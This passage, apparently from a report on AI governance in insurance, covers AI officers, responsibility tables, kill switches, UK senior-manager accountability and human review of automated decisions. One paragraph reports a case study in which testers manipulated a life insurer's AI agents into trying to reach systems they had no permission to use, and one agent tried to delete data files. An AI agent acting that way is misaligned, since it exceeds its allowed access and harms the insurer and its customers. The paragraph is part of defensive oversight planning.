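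The main reason to appoint an AI officer is that machine-learning experts are scarce, and few insurers can afford one in every control function. One well-qualified person can maintain the register, explain models to the lawyers and notice when two departments are buying the same product. But the officer is not one of Solvency II's key functions, so the law doesn't guarantee the officer independence or access to the board, and the insurer has to provide both. Business managers may also start treating AI as the officer's problem. The appointment has made oversight worse if the head of motor claims responds to payment errors by referring them to the AI officer.

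Many AI officers are also expected to promote AI within the firm. An officer with a target for the number of new systems should not help decide whether those systems are safe enough to launch.

For a medium-sized or large insurer, the best arrangement is probably to leave legal duties where they are, have each function do its own checks, and add a committee and an AI officer. The committee discusses only new systems with a high impact rank and major changes to existing ones, because reviewing every document-summarising tool would waste time and encourage staff to avoid the register. The AI officer sits in the second line, runs the register and provides expertise, but does not build AI systems. A small insurer with four models doesn't need an officer, and its committee could be a monthly meeting of the heads of its control functions.

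### Sound practices from the Financial Stability Board

International guidance is flexible on the choice. On 15 October 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published 12 practices for financial firms that use AI. DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026) reports that they are voluntary. Four cover firm-wide governance, including clear responsibilities, and eight cover individual systems, including testing, human oversight and the management of outside suppliers.

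The June consultation draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) accepted centralised, decentralised and hybrid ways of dividing the work. Centralised arrangements offer consistent standards, while decentralised ones make better use of each business unit's knowledge. The draft called it essential in every case to keep risk management, testing and audit separate from the teams that develop AI. It also suggested that firms record who is responsible at each stage in a responsibility matrix, a table that matches tasks to people.

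The draft also proposed that staff who took no part in designing a system should monitor it after launch. OSFI is less strict, making the owner responsible for coordinating monitoring and allowing the owner to also be the developer, though someone independent must still review the model. The draft's stricter approach is better because developers may dismiss early signs of failure as normal problems with a new system. But they also know best where a model is likely to fail, so a sensible firm would ask them what to monitor and have someone else check the results.

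### A responsibility table for the two systems

The table below applies these principles to the imaginary insurer. Each step has one owner for each system. The claims director is the executive above the head of motor claims, and the life director is the one above the chief underwriter. The validators work for the chief risk officer.

| Step | Owner, motor-claims model | Owner, life-underwriting model | Must be consulted | Can stop the system |
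|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the purpose and rank the impact | Head of motor claims | Chief underwriter | Risk management, compliance, actuarial function, data protection officer | Chief risk officer |
| Choose the data | Head of data science | Chief underwriter | Data protection officer, compliance, actuarial function | Head of compliance |
| Build or buy | Head of data science | Head of procurement | Future users, validators, IT security, legal | Claims or life director |
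| Validate | Head of validation | Head of validation | Developers or vendor, users, actuarial function | Chief risk officer |
| Approve the launch | Claims director | Life director | Risk management, compliance, actuarial function, data protection officer | Chief risk officer |
| Review individual cases | Claims team leader | Underwriting team leader | Compliance, on instructions to reviewers | Head of motor claims or chief underwriter |
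| Monitor the results | Claims quality manager | Underwriting quality manager | Validators, complaints team, actuarial function, data protection officer | Head of motor claims or chief underwriter; chief risk officer if they do not act |
| Change the model | Head of motor claims | Chief underwriter | Same people as for the launch, plus validators | Chief risk officer |
| Audit the arrangement | Head of internal audit | Head of internal audit | Nobody, though audit can question everyone | Board, after audit reports |
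| Retire the model | Head of motor claims | Chief underwriter | IT, complaints team, actuarial function, data protection officer | Claims or life director |

Business executives approve the launches because their departments take the risk, and the chief risk officer can block a launch. If the chief risk officer gave the approval instead, the second line would be checking its own business decision. The power to block has little effect if the chief risk officer never uses it, so a board should ask how often launches have been blocked.

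The data protection officer appears repeatedly in the consultation column but can't stop anything, because a formal veto over processing would bring the officer close to determining how the firm uses personal data, which is the conflict the Court described in *X-FAB Dresden*. The head of compliance can stop unlawful use of data on the officer's advice. If neither compliance nor the executive acts, the officer takes the matter to the board.

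The actuarial function is consulted throughout, even on the life model, in which it has a direct interest because it gives an opinion on underwriting. The validators lead validation because this insurer's pricing actuaries help decide what the higher premiums should be. Since actuaries understand mortality better than most validators, the validators borrow an actuary who had no part in that decision.

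The vendor built the life model but owns no step in the table. It has its own duties under the AI Act, but the insurer needs one of its own employees to answer for each step. This matters most when the vendor changes the model. If the vendor can install an update overnight, the chief underwriter is nominally responsible for a change he or she never saw. The contract should require advance notice and let the insurer keep the old version until the validators have tested the new one. OSFI lists poor monitoring results and changes to algorithms, parameters and data sources among the events that should prompt a fresh review.

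A bank could use much the same table for a credit-scoring model. The head of consumer lending would be the owner, and the bank would consult the people who calculate expected loan losses instead of the actuarial function.

### Making it possible to stop a system

A firm can easily give someone the power to stop a system, but using that power can be expensive because staff have to take over the system's work. The motor model sends 72,000 claims a year to fast payment, or about 288 each working day. If the head of motor claims switches it off and a claims handler can settle 12 of these simple claims a day, the insurer needs 24 more handlers. Without them, customers wait weeks for their cars, complaints increase, and the head of motor claims comes under pressure to switch the model back on before anyone has fixed it.

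The Financial Stability Board's June draft described "kill switches" ranging from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover to people. For the motor model, a partial stop might keep fast payment for claims below €1,000 and send the rest to handlers. OSFI expects firms to have contingency plans for a model that fails or becomes unavailable, and suggests keeping a retired model for a time as a fallback. The insurer should test its plan during normal operations, because otherwise it may discover during a failure that nobody has maintained the old system.

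Stopping the life model would be less disruptive, since underwriters already confirm every higher premium and refusal. Article 26 of the AI Act also requires the insurer to suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities if it has reason to think that the model puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The chief underwriter shouldn't need a committee meeting before suspending the model.

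AI agents need to be stopped faster than either of these models. DIGIT describes a Financial Stability Board case study in which a large life insurer tested its AI agents. Testers could manipulate them into trying to access systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A head of claims would not notice this in a monthly report. If the insurer adds agents, it should let IT security cut off their access immediately, at any hour, and explain the decision to the business afterwards.

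Retiring a model also takes planning. OSFI lists repeated monitoring failures and excessive overrides, where staff reject the model's output too often, as reasons to retire a model. It expects the firm to keep the model and its documentation for a set period. The life insurer has good reason to keep them, because an applicant it refused in 2028 may complain in 2031, and it will need to reconstruct what the model recommended and why. But the records contain medical information about people who never became customers. The data protection officer will want a date for deleting them, the complaints team will want to keep them longer, and the chief underwriter has to settle the date before the model is retired.

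## Naming the senior managers and directors who answer for AI

The responsibility table assigns each step to an owner inside the insurer, but an owner who neglects a step may face only a poor appraisal. In the UK, a regulator can fine that person. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives accountable for everything their parts of a bank or insurer do, including their use of AI.

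The regime grew out of the financial crisis. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Both excuses are easy to make about AI, since few executives understand the models and committees often approve them.

### How the UK regime works

The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to insurers since 2018. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs it jointly with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. A firm needs a regulator's approval before appointing someone to a "senior management function", such as chief executive or chief risk officer. It sends the regulator a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the person will answer for. It also keeps a map of how the statements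 fit together, which should expose any gaps.

The statement matters because of the duty of responsibility. To penalise a manager under this duty, a regulator must show that the firm broke a rule and that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned. It must also show that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing. The 2013 legislation would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulator in 2016.

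Conduct rules also require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively and to make sure it complies with regulation, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. Another rule lets them delegate, but only to a suitable person whose work they oversee. A claims director can therefore leave the daily running of the motor model to the head of motor claims, but must keep asking how it is performing.

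There is no complete list of reasonable steps. Under its handbook, the FCA considers matters such as what the manager knew or should have known, how well they supervised delegated work, and how quickly they responded to a problem. It considers the circumstances at the time, so a decision that turned out badly may still have been reasonable.

Suppose the imaginary insurer were in the UK, and its staff checked a random sample of 600 fast payments each month. They usually find 6 underpaid customers, or 1%. In April repair prices rise, and they find 24, or 4%. The model sends about 6,000 claims a month to fast payment, so the monthly number of underpaid customers has probably risen from around 60 to around 240. A claims director who restricts fast payment within a week and repays those customers has a good answer for the regulator. If the director waits three months, the insurer underpays about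 540 more customers than usual, and the director will find it much harder to blame the model.

### Which roles touch AI

The regulators give each senior management function a number. These are the ones most likely to involve AI at an insurer.

| Role | UK function | Likely responsibility for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | SMF1 | Dividing responsibility among senior managers without leaving gaps |
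| Chief risk officer | SMF4 | Risk controls, including model validation |
| Head of internal audit | SMF5 | Auditing those controls |
| Head of compliance | SMF16 | Checking that AI systems comply with financial regulation |
| Head of a business area who holds no other function | SMF18 | AI systems used in that area, such as a claims model |
| Chief actuary | SMF20 | Effects on reserves, and the opinion on underwriting |
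| Chief underwriting officer | SMF23 | Underwriting models at a general insurer |
| Chief operations officer | SMF24 | The technology that AI systems run on |

None of these functions is specific to AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA and the PRA told Parliament that they saw no need for an AI-specific one, which in practice focuses attention on the chief operations officer and the chief risk officer. But the law firm doubts that other senior managers could escape responsibility by pointing to those two. For example, an executive responsible for the fair handling of insurance claims remains responsible when a model handles them.

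This seems the right approach because, if a single executive answered for AI, business managers could treat it as that executive's problem, just as they can with an AI officer. The executive would also have to judge claims, lending and pricing decisions without running any of those departments.

The data protection officer is not on the list either. UK data law, like the GDPR, bars the officer from taking on conflicting duties, and answering for an AI system would be one. The executive whose department uses the data should answer for using it lawfully, with the officer's advice on file.

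Some non-executive directors are senior managers too, including the chair of the board and the chairs of its risk and audit committees. They answer for how they lead the board or committee, not for running the business. If the risk committee never discussed a model that handles €300 million of claims a year, its chair could reasonably face questions about that omission, but not about a coding error in the model.

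The certification part of the regime requires firms to check every year that staff below senior manager level who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs. It specifically covers people who approve or monitor trading algorithms. It has no equivalent category for people who oversee models that decide loans or claims, even though these models affect far more members of the public.

### The 2026 reforms

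The UK government and the regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, sets out changes that need new legislation. The main ones are:

- The law will no longer prescribe how firms write and update statements of responsibilities. The regulators will decide this in their own rules.
- For some roles, a firm will be able to appoint a senior manager after its own checks and notify the regulator, without waiting for approval. These managers will have the same duties as the others.
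- The certification requirements, including the yearly check, will leave the statute book, and the regulators can replace them with lighter rules.
- Firms will lose their statutory duty to train staff in the conduct rules and to report breaches of them, though the regulators can set requirements of their own.

The government will introduce the legislation when parliamentary time allows, after which the regulators plan to consult on the detailed rules. The duty of responsibility will remain, so the reforms do little to reduce a senior manager's exposure if an AI system harms customers.

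The change to statements of responsibilities could still cause trouble. Many of the 58 respondents to the government's consultation disliked having to update a statement for small changes, such as temporary cover or a new reporting line. The complaint is fair, but a model can do a lot of damage while somebody is covering for the claims director. Several respondents suggested keeping internal records of minor changes instead. Firms should do this for important AI systems whether or not the new rules require it.

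### Ireland, Australia and the rest of the EU

Ireland has the regime closest to the UK's. Its Senior Executive Accountability Regime has applied to banks, most insurers and some investment firms since July 2024. Like the UK regime, it uses statements of responsibilities and a duty to take reasonable steps. The Irish list of senior roles has included a head of claims, which makes it easier to identify who answers for a claims model than in the UK, where the firm has to work out who that is.

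Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers since March 2025. It also requires executives to take reasonable steps, but relies on different penalties. The regulators can disqualify an executive but cannot fine one directly. Firms must normally hold back at least 40% of an executive's variable pay for four years, and reduce it if the executive fails in the duty. Deferred pay suits AI quite well, because a biased underwriting model might operate for years before anyone notices.

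Elsewhere in the EU, insurance law has no equivalent. The revised banking directive requires banks to write individual statements of duties for their senior managers and heads of control functions, but it does not add a duty like the UK's. An insurer in France or Germany can write such statements voluntarily and would gain most of the clarity without the threat of a fine.

### The demand for clearer guidance

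In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the UK regulators for doing too little about AI. Its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the committee wanted the guidance to explain how much assurance senior managers need to avoid blame for harm caused through AI. The MPs had heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque systems, and that fear of personal liability might be discouraging firms from using AI.

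The regulators did not accept all of this. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Bank of England rejected the suggestion that it was waiting to see what happened, and that the FCA pointed to a 2024 document in which it had explained how the regime applies to AI.

In July, Mills (2026) published the most detailed official assessment, *The Mills Review*, which the FCA's board had commissioned. He concluded that the regime works well when AI assists people or recommends a decision to them. He expected more difficulty when AI prepares an action for a person to approve, and most when it acts alone while a person monitors the results. Opaque models that change over time could make it hard to identify who was really responsible, or to show that anyone had "meaningful human control". The motor model's 72,000 unreviewed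 payments a year fall into the category where he expected the most difficulty.

Mills suggested that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show that they took reasonable steps, and monitor whether the rules need to change as AI becomes more autonomous. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England similarly warned that regulators must keep asking whether their existing frameworks are sufficient, as Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* notes. Mills did not recommend replacing the regime, and no firm that responded to his review wanted it replaced. Lawyers at Skadden (Kirk, Toms and colleagues) point out in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that he did not recommend a new AI role either.

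In October the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes them as guidance to help firms apply the existing rules. Writing in the trade magazine *Investment Week*, Rundle (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026) complained that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. If he is right, the committee's main request remains unanswered, although the FCA added a page of expectations for AI agents in November.

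The FCA has some reason to avoid precise standards. An error rate that is tolerable when sorting post would be unacceptable when refusing life insurance, and firms might stop testing once they met the official minimum. But the FCA could publish hypothetical cases and explain who would be liable in each. Cases in which the manager would not be liable would be especially useful, because cautious managers need to know when they have done enough.

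### Answering for a system that nobody can inspect

Supporters of personal accountability argue that people pay more attention to a risk when they bear it themselves. Mills adds that a firm racing to adopt AI might treat regulatory fines as a cost of growth, but an executive is less likely to see damage to his or her own career that way.

Critics reply that nobody can take reasonable steps to oversee a system they cannot inspect. Addleshaw Goddard points out that detailed checks on a vendor's "black box" may not be realistic. It gives the example of a senior manager who introduces a tool that tested well, after being advised that it might sometimes fail in ways that the technology of the day could not prevent. Average processing times fall from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same result as before, but in the other 5% of cases the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.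 Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally to blame, but admits that the point is arguable under the current rules.

For the imaginary insurer, with 120,000 motor claims a year, 5% would be 6,000 customers. The decision to launch might well have been reasonable. But the duty also covers continuing breaches, so the manager's position would depend heavily on how quickly the insurer found and compensated those customers. Neither task requires understanding the model's inner workings.

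The closest enforcement case concerns TSB, a UK bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in 2018. The resulting failures disrupted branches, telephone banking and online accounts. In 2022 the regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. The following year the PRA fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its outsourcing properly. The PRA criticised him for failing to get enough assurance that the main supplier was ready, but did not expect him to have read the code. The same criticism could apply to an executive who accepts an AI vendor's word that its model is accurate.

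However, the platform was conventional software and failed publicly within hours, whereas AI errors can be spread thinly across thousands of customers. Addleshaw Goddard notes that most past enforcement predates AI, so managers can only guess how a regulator would treat an error that took two years to find.

A different objection is that blame may fall on somebody more junior. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), studied accidents involving automated systems, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. She argued that people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She called this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

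This pattern appeared in Arizona after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault, because she had been looking away from the road. But the company had assigned her alone to watch a system that rarely needed her to step in, and people are bad at staying attentive in that kind of job.

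The handler who accepted the wrong label in the water-damage claim described earlier is in a similar position. The insurer could discipline the handler for not reading the file, which contained the right answer. The UK's conduct rules apply even to the handler, who must act with due skill, care and diligence. But the insurer may also have given each handler too many files to read properly.

Supporters of the regime can fairly respond that it places blame on senior managers, who answer for the handlers' workload as well as for the model. That only works if the regulator asks about the workload. Kirk and colleagues advise that simply saying a person remains in the loop is unlikely to satisfy the regime, and that firms should document what that person is expected to do and when they can intervene. Unless the regulators write an equivalent rule, the planned repeal of the duty to report conduct-rule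 breaches could make it harder for them to notice a firm that repeatedly disciplines handlers for a model's mistakes.

Senior managers can become crumple zones too. Mills accepts that they remain accountable even when parts of a model's behaviour are outside their direct control. A UK executive might be fined for an error made by a vendor in another country. But the executive chose to use the vendor's model and could have limited what it did, powers a junior reviewer usually lacks.

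### Whether personal accountability changes conduct

The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020. Around 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were describing their own conduct to their regulator. The survey also could not show how they would have behaved without the regime.

HM Treasury's 2026 review also relies on opinions. Most respondents supported keeping individual accountability while cutting the paperwork. Firms with many certified staff said they carried out thousands of yearly assessments with no clear benefit, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. Some said the regime deterred candidates from abroad, particularly from the United States. These complaints came largely from the firms that bear the costs, but they show how a rule about responsibility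 can turn into form-filling.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, 2021) offers better evidence on liability. It studies bankers in nineteenth-century New England who were personally liable for some of their banks' losses. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the laws took effect. Bankers who married later therefore had less to lose than otherwise similar colleagues. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. Personal liability seems to have made bankers more careful, but they risked their household wealth on decisions they understood well, whereas a modern claims director risks a fine over a model that he or she may barely understand.

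*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an experiment that comes closer to AI. Students performed a simulated flying task with help from a computer that sometimes gave wrong advice or missed a problem. Those held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer of the errors that come from relying too much on the computer. However, the students were accountable for their own work at the screen, so the experiment does not show whether holding an executive accountable makes a reviewer three levels below more alert.

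The evidence suggests that personal accountability makes people more careful. There is much less reason to think that it makes them better at finding a model's errors, and no study has measured its effect on AI in financial firms. The case for naming an owner rests more on the practical need for someone who has the authority to stop a model when it goes wrong and knows that the decision is theirs.

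### A responsibility statement for the claims model

Under the UK regime, the imaginary insurer's claims director would probably hold SMF18. The part of the director's statement covering the motor-claims model could read as follows.

> The Claims Director is responsible for all decisions on motor claims, including those the claims-triage model makes or influences. The Claims Director approves the model's launch and any major change to it, sets the limits within which the insurer pays claims without human review, and ensures that claims handlers have the time, training and authority to disagree with the model. Each month, the Claims Director reviews figures on incorrect payments, unnecessary investigations, complaints and overrides. If the model is harming customers, the Claims Director restricts or suspends it. The Head of Motor Claims runs the model from day to day and may suspend it without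 permission, but the Claims Director oversees this work and remains responsible for it. The Deputy Claims Director takes over the Claims Director's responsibilities during any absence and records the dates. The Chief Risk Officer is responsible for independent validation and may block a launch, and the Chief Operations Officer is responsible for the technology on which the model runs. Neither role reduces the Claims Director's responsibility for the fair treatment of claimants.

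Because the statement includes the words "makes or influences", the director cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that a handler, not the model, made the decision. The sentence on time and training makes the director responsible for an impossible workload. A vaguer statement, such as "supports the responsible use of AI in claims", would be easier to sign, but everyone would argue about its meaning after something went wrong.

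The statement shows who was responsible, but the insurer also needs records from the time, such as these, to show that the director took reasonable steps.

| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Launch paper, with test results, known weaknesses and rejected alternatives | The director understood the main risks before accepting them |
| Advice from validators, compliance, actuaries and the data protection officer, with the director's replies | The director listened to experts and dealt with their objections |
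| Limits on fast payment, with the date of and reason for each change | Somebody chose how far the model could act alone |
| Notes of delegation and temporary cover | Who was in charge on a particular day |
| Monthly reports, with the director's questions and decisions | The director read the figures and acted on them |
| Handlers' caseloads, training and override rates | Handlers had a realistic chance to disagree with the model |
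| Log of errors, with the dates of discovery, correction and compensation | The insurer did not let a known problem continue |
| Results of the latest test of the plan for switching off the model | The director could actually have stopped it |

Extensive records do not prove much by themselves. For example, twelve monthly reports without a question from the director would suggest that nobody was reading them.

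The director should also record decisions not to act. If the April sample had contained 9 underpaid customers instead of the usual 6, waiting for the May figures would have been reasonable, because a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Without a note written at the time, a regulator three years later could not tell whether the director had decided to wait or had neglected the problem.

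## Choosing where a person decides, approves or monitors

The claims director's statement makes the director responsible for the limits within which the insurer pays claims without human review. To set those limits, the director must choose what a person does in each kind of decision the model affects. This choice determines how many staff the insurer needs, which errors it can catch and, for some decisions about individuals, whether it acts lawfully.

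### Four ways to involve a person

| Arrangement | What the person does | What the person can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decide with AI advice | Reads the case, considers the advice and reaches a conclusion | Errors that the advice made look plausible |
| Approve each output | Accepts or rejects a decision the AI has prepared | Evidence the AI left out of its summary |
| Review some cases | Checks a random sample, the cases the system flags, or both | Errors in all the other cases |
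| Watch the totals | Monitors payments, refusals and complaints, and can stop the system | Errors too few to move the totals |

Deciding and approving can look identical in a procedure manual. An underwriter who reads the medical report before seeing the model's recommendation is deciding. If the recommendation appears first, above a button marked "accept", the same underwriter is often only approving, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The handler in the water-damage case was supposed to decide the claim but in practice approved a label.

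### The autonomy spectrum

Mills describes these choices as a spectrum of five human roles, which he credits to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues. An operator uses AI as a tool, for example to summarise a customer's identity documents. A collaborator works alongside it, for example when an investigator and an AI prepare a money-laundering case file together. A consultant guides an AI that does most of the work, such as one that recommends business loans and leaves unusual cases to underwriters. An approver authorises what the AI has prepared, such as a suspicious activity report. An observer monitors an AI that acts by itself within agreed limits.

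The consultant role is the least clear. In one place Mills writes that the AI recommends and the human decides, and in another that the AI leads and the human gives guidance. The law firm TLT's summary, *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, uses the second version. An underwriter who only gives guidance on unusual cases does not decide the ordinary ones, so a firm that uses the term should record who makes the final decision.

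Mills expected senior managers' accountability to come under pressure in the last two roles, although even a consultant may need to challenge the AI effectively. An approver still authorises the important steps, but the AI has chosen what to put forward, so much depends on permissions and safeguards set in advance.

When a person only observes the system, no employee makes the individual decision, so none can explain their reasoning if a customer complains. Kirk and colleagues note that Mills wants firms to show good outcomes through continuous monitoring instead of one-time validation.

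Mills's spectrum measures how much the human role changes, so he sees little extra autonomy when a bank adds AI to a loan assessment that was already automatic. This is a weakness, because rejected applicants still get no human review. The bank should put such a system at the observer stage, however long it has been automatic.

TLT advises firms to map where their current and planned systems sit on the spectrum. The AI register is the obvious place for this, with a separate entry for each type of decision. The motor-claims model needs several entries because staff treat its fast payments very differently from its referrals to investigators.

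### Decisions the law won't leave to a machine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The article allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

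The conditions are stricter for health data and other sensitive data. The firm then needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This affects even the 14,000 standard offers the life-underwriting model makes each year, because Article 22 has no exemption for favourable decisions. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the contract exception, so firms should check which wording is in force.)

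A firm can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who clicks "accept". Europe's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines revised in 2018 that human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), the EU Court of Justice went further and held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in applicants' legal protection, since the agency would escape Article 22 and the lender usually could not explain the score. The Court also treated the article as a ban in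 principle, so customers don't have to object before it protects them.

The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. The EU Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it, so a firm cannot rely on any particular override rate. The ruling concerned two separate companies, but the reasoning could apply within one insurer. If underwriters nearly always follow the life model, a court might treat its recommendation as the decision, even if an underwriter signs the letter.

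The UK loosened these rules when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. Firms have much more freedom to automate significant decisions, but must tell the customer about them and let the customer comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. With these safeguards, UK data law would allow an insurer to refuse motor claims automatically. Tight restrictions remain for sensitive data, so a life insurer using medical reports would usually need explicit consent.

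Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, override them and stop them. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every credit or insurance decision. An insurer could therefore satisfy it by having a well-trained person monitor the system, and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR because nobody considered the individual applicant's case.

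### Authority, information, competence and time

These rules suggest a practical test. A human review is real only if the reviewer has authority, information, competence and time.

- **Authority** means that the reviewer can change the result without asking permission or suffering for it. If agreeing with the model takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of justification, handlers have less authority than their job descriptions suggest.
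- **Information** means the original evidence, such as the plumber's report, as well as the model's summary of it.
- **Competence** covers both the subject and the system. An experienced underwriter may still not know that the life model often misreads handwritten notes.
- **Time** is the condition firms most easily overlook, because none of these laws sets a minimum number of minutes.

A review has to pass on all four. The review in the water-damage case failed for lack of time.

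Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack information or rely too readily on the model. He wants firms to specify the reviewer's task, what information the reviewer will see, and how to record and escalate disagreements. Specifying this also protects reviewers, who are clearly not at fault if their instructions allow 20 minutes per file but their workload leaves only three.

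### Criteria for choosing

Mills expects firms to automate routine actions that are easy to reverse and keep stronger controls on those that are valuable or matter a lot to the customer. Harm and reversibility are the right criteria to start with. An insurer that underpays a repair bill by €80 can send the money later. But if it wrongly refuses life cover and the applicant dies before anyone notices, the family has no policy to claim on.

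High volume is a reason not to have a person decide every claim, since a person can't read 72,000 claims carefully. But it also means that one flaw can affect thousands of customers, so the insurer should sample claims and watch the totals. It should be wary of adding a quick approval step, which costs money and may catch very little.

Many models produce a confidence score for each case, which the insurer can use to send doubtful cases to handlers. Suppose a model processes 10,000 claims and flags 1,000 as doubtful. If it is wrong on 20% of the flagged claims and 2% of the rest, it makes 200 errors among the flagged claims and 180 among the others. Even perfect reviewers who see only the flagged claims would miss 180 of the 380 errors. The insurer therefore also needs to review a random sample of the unflagged claims. The water-damage model may well have produced a high confidence score,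 because "corrosion" usually does indicate a slow leak.

The insurer should also check that the model's confidence scores match its actual accuracy. If the model is right on only 80% of the claims where it reports 95% confidence, a rule that skips review of those claims will let through four times as many errors as the insurer expects.

### Treating refusals and approvals differently

The most important factor is whether the outcome is bad for the customer. An insurer has good reason to look for mistaken approvals because it loses money on them. It has less reason to look for mistaken refusals, where the customer bears the loss, and many customers will not complain because they assume the insurer is right or lack the energy for a dispute. Such errors can even make the insurer's results look better, as in the water-damage case. Several US states apply similar reasoning to health insurance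 by requiring a clinician to make certain decisions to deny care.

Reviewing only refusals misses harmful approvals, such as a loan to somebody who can't afford the repayments. If reviewers can only turn a "no" into a "yes", the decisions they wrongly overturn will all become approvals, and the firm's losses may rise. Fraudsters will also learn which claims nobody checks. Reviewing a random sample of approvals deals with much of this without requiring a person to open every file.

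Firms also need a broad definition of refusal. An offer of €1,800 for a €2,400 repair is partly a refusal, even if the system records it as a payment. A referral to an investigator isn't a refusal, but an honest driver may wait weeks for the money. The imaginary insurer could divide its decisions like this.

| Decision | Role of staff | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motor: pay the full amount claimed | Check 600 random payments a month and watch the totals | High volume, and the insurer can correct most errors |
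| Motor: offer less than the amount claimed | A handler approves each offer | The customer loses money |
| Motor: send to an investigator | A handler approves each referral | Delay and suspicion harm honest customers |
| Motor: refuse | A handler decides | The customer loses the whole claim |
| Life: offer standard terms | Check a random sample, having obtained explicit consent | A favourable result, but the model uses health data |
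| Life: charge more or refuse | An underwriter decides, with the model's advice | Serious harm that may be impossible to reverse |

Having a person approve referrals to investigators would be a new step for this insurer. The model makes 9,600 referrals a year, so checking each for 10 minutes would take 1,600 hours a year, or about one full-time job. That seems a reasonable amount of work to spare honest drivers an investigation.

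### How a budget decides whether review is real

A larger insurer might receive 200,000 claims a year and use a model that proposes refusing 12% of them. If its policy is that a person must review all 24,000 proposed refusals, at 20 minutes each, the reviews take 8,000 hours a year. If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours, the insurer needs five reviewers, and more once it allows for training and meetings.

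The same 24,000 reviews take 600 hours at 90 seconds each, less than half of one person's working year. In 90 seconds, a reviewer can read the model's summary and perhaps glance at one document.

Review time can fall from 20 minutes per file to something close to 90 seconds without anyone proposing to abolish human review. The claims department asks for five reviewers, the finance department approves one, and each file now gets four minutes. The policy still requires a person to review every refusal, and the records show 24,000 approvals. In effect, the finance department has decided whether reviewers have enough time to examine the files properly, probably without realising it.

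| Full-time reviewers | Minutes available for each refusal |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 |

The saving is small compared with the money at stake. At €60,000 a year each, five reviewers cost €300,000 a year, while the proposed refusals are worth €60 million if the average claim is €2,500. If the model is wrong on 3% of them, 720 customers would lose a total of €1.8 million. But the insurer keeps that money unless somebody notices the errors, so a purely financial calculation may favour the shorter review.

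The insurer should set the number of minutes allowed for a proper review and calculate the headcount from that. It can estimate this time by having experienced handlers review a sample of files without seeing the model's answer. The claims director should approve the allowance, and any later budget cut should go to the director as a proposal to shorten the review.

The calculation also has to account for unusually busy months. If a hailstorm raises proposed refusals by half and the insurer still has five reviewers, each file gets about 13 minutes. The insurer could borrow staff, let the queue grow or temporarily stop the model from proposing refusals. Customers dislike queues, but a queue is visible, whereas a rushed review looks the same in the records as a careful one.

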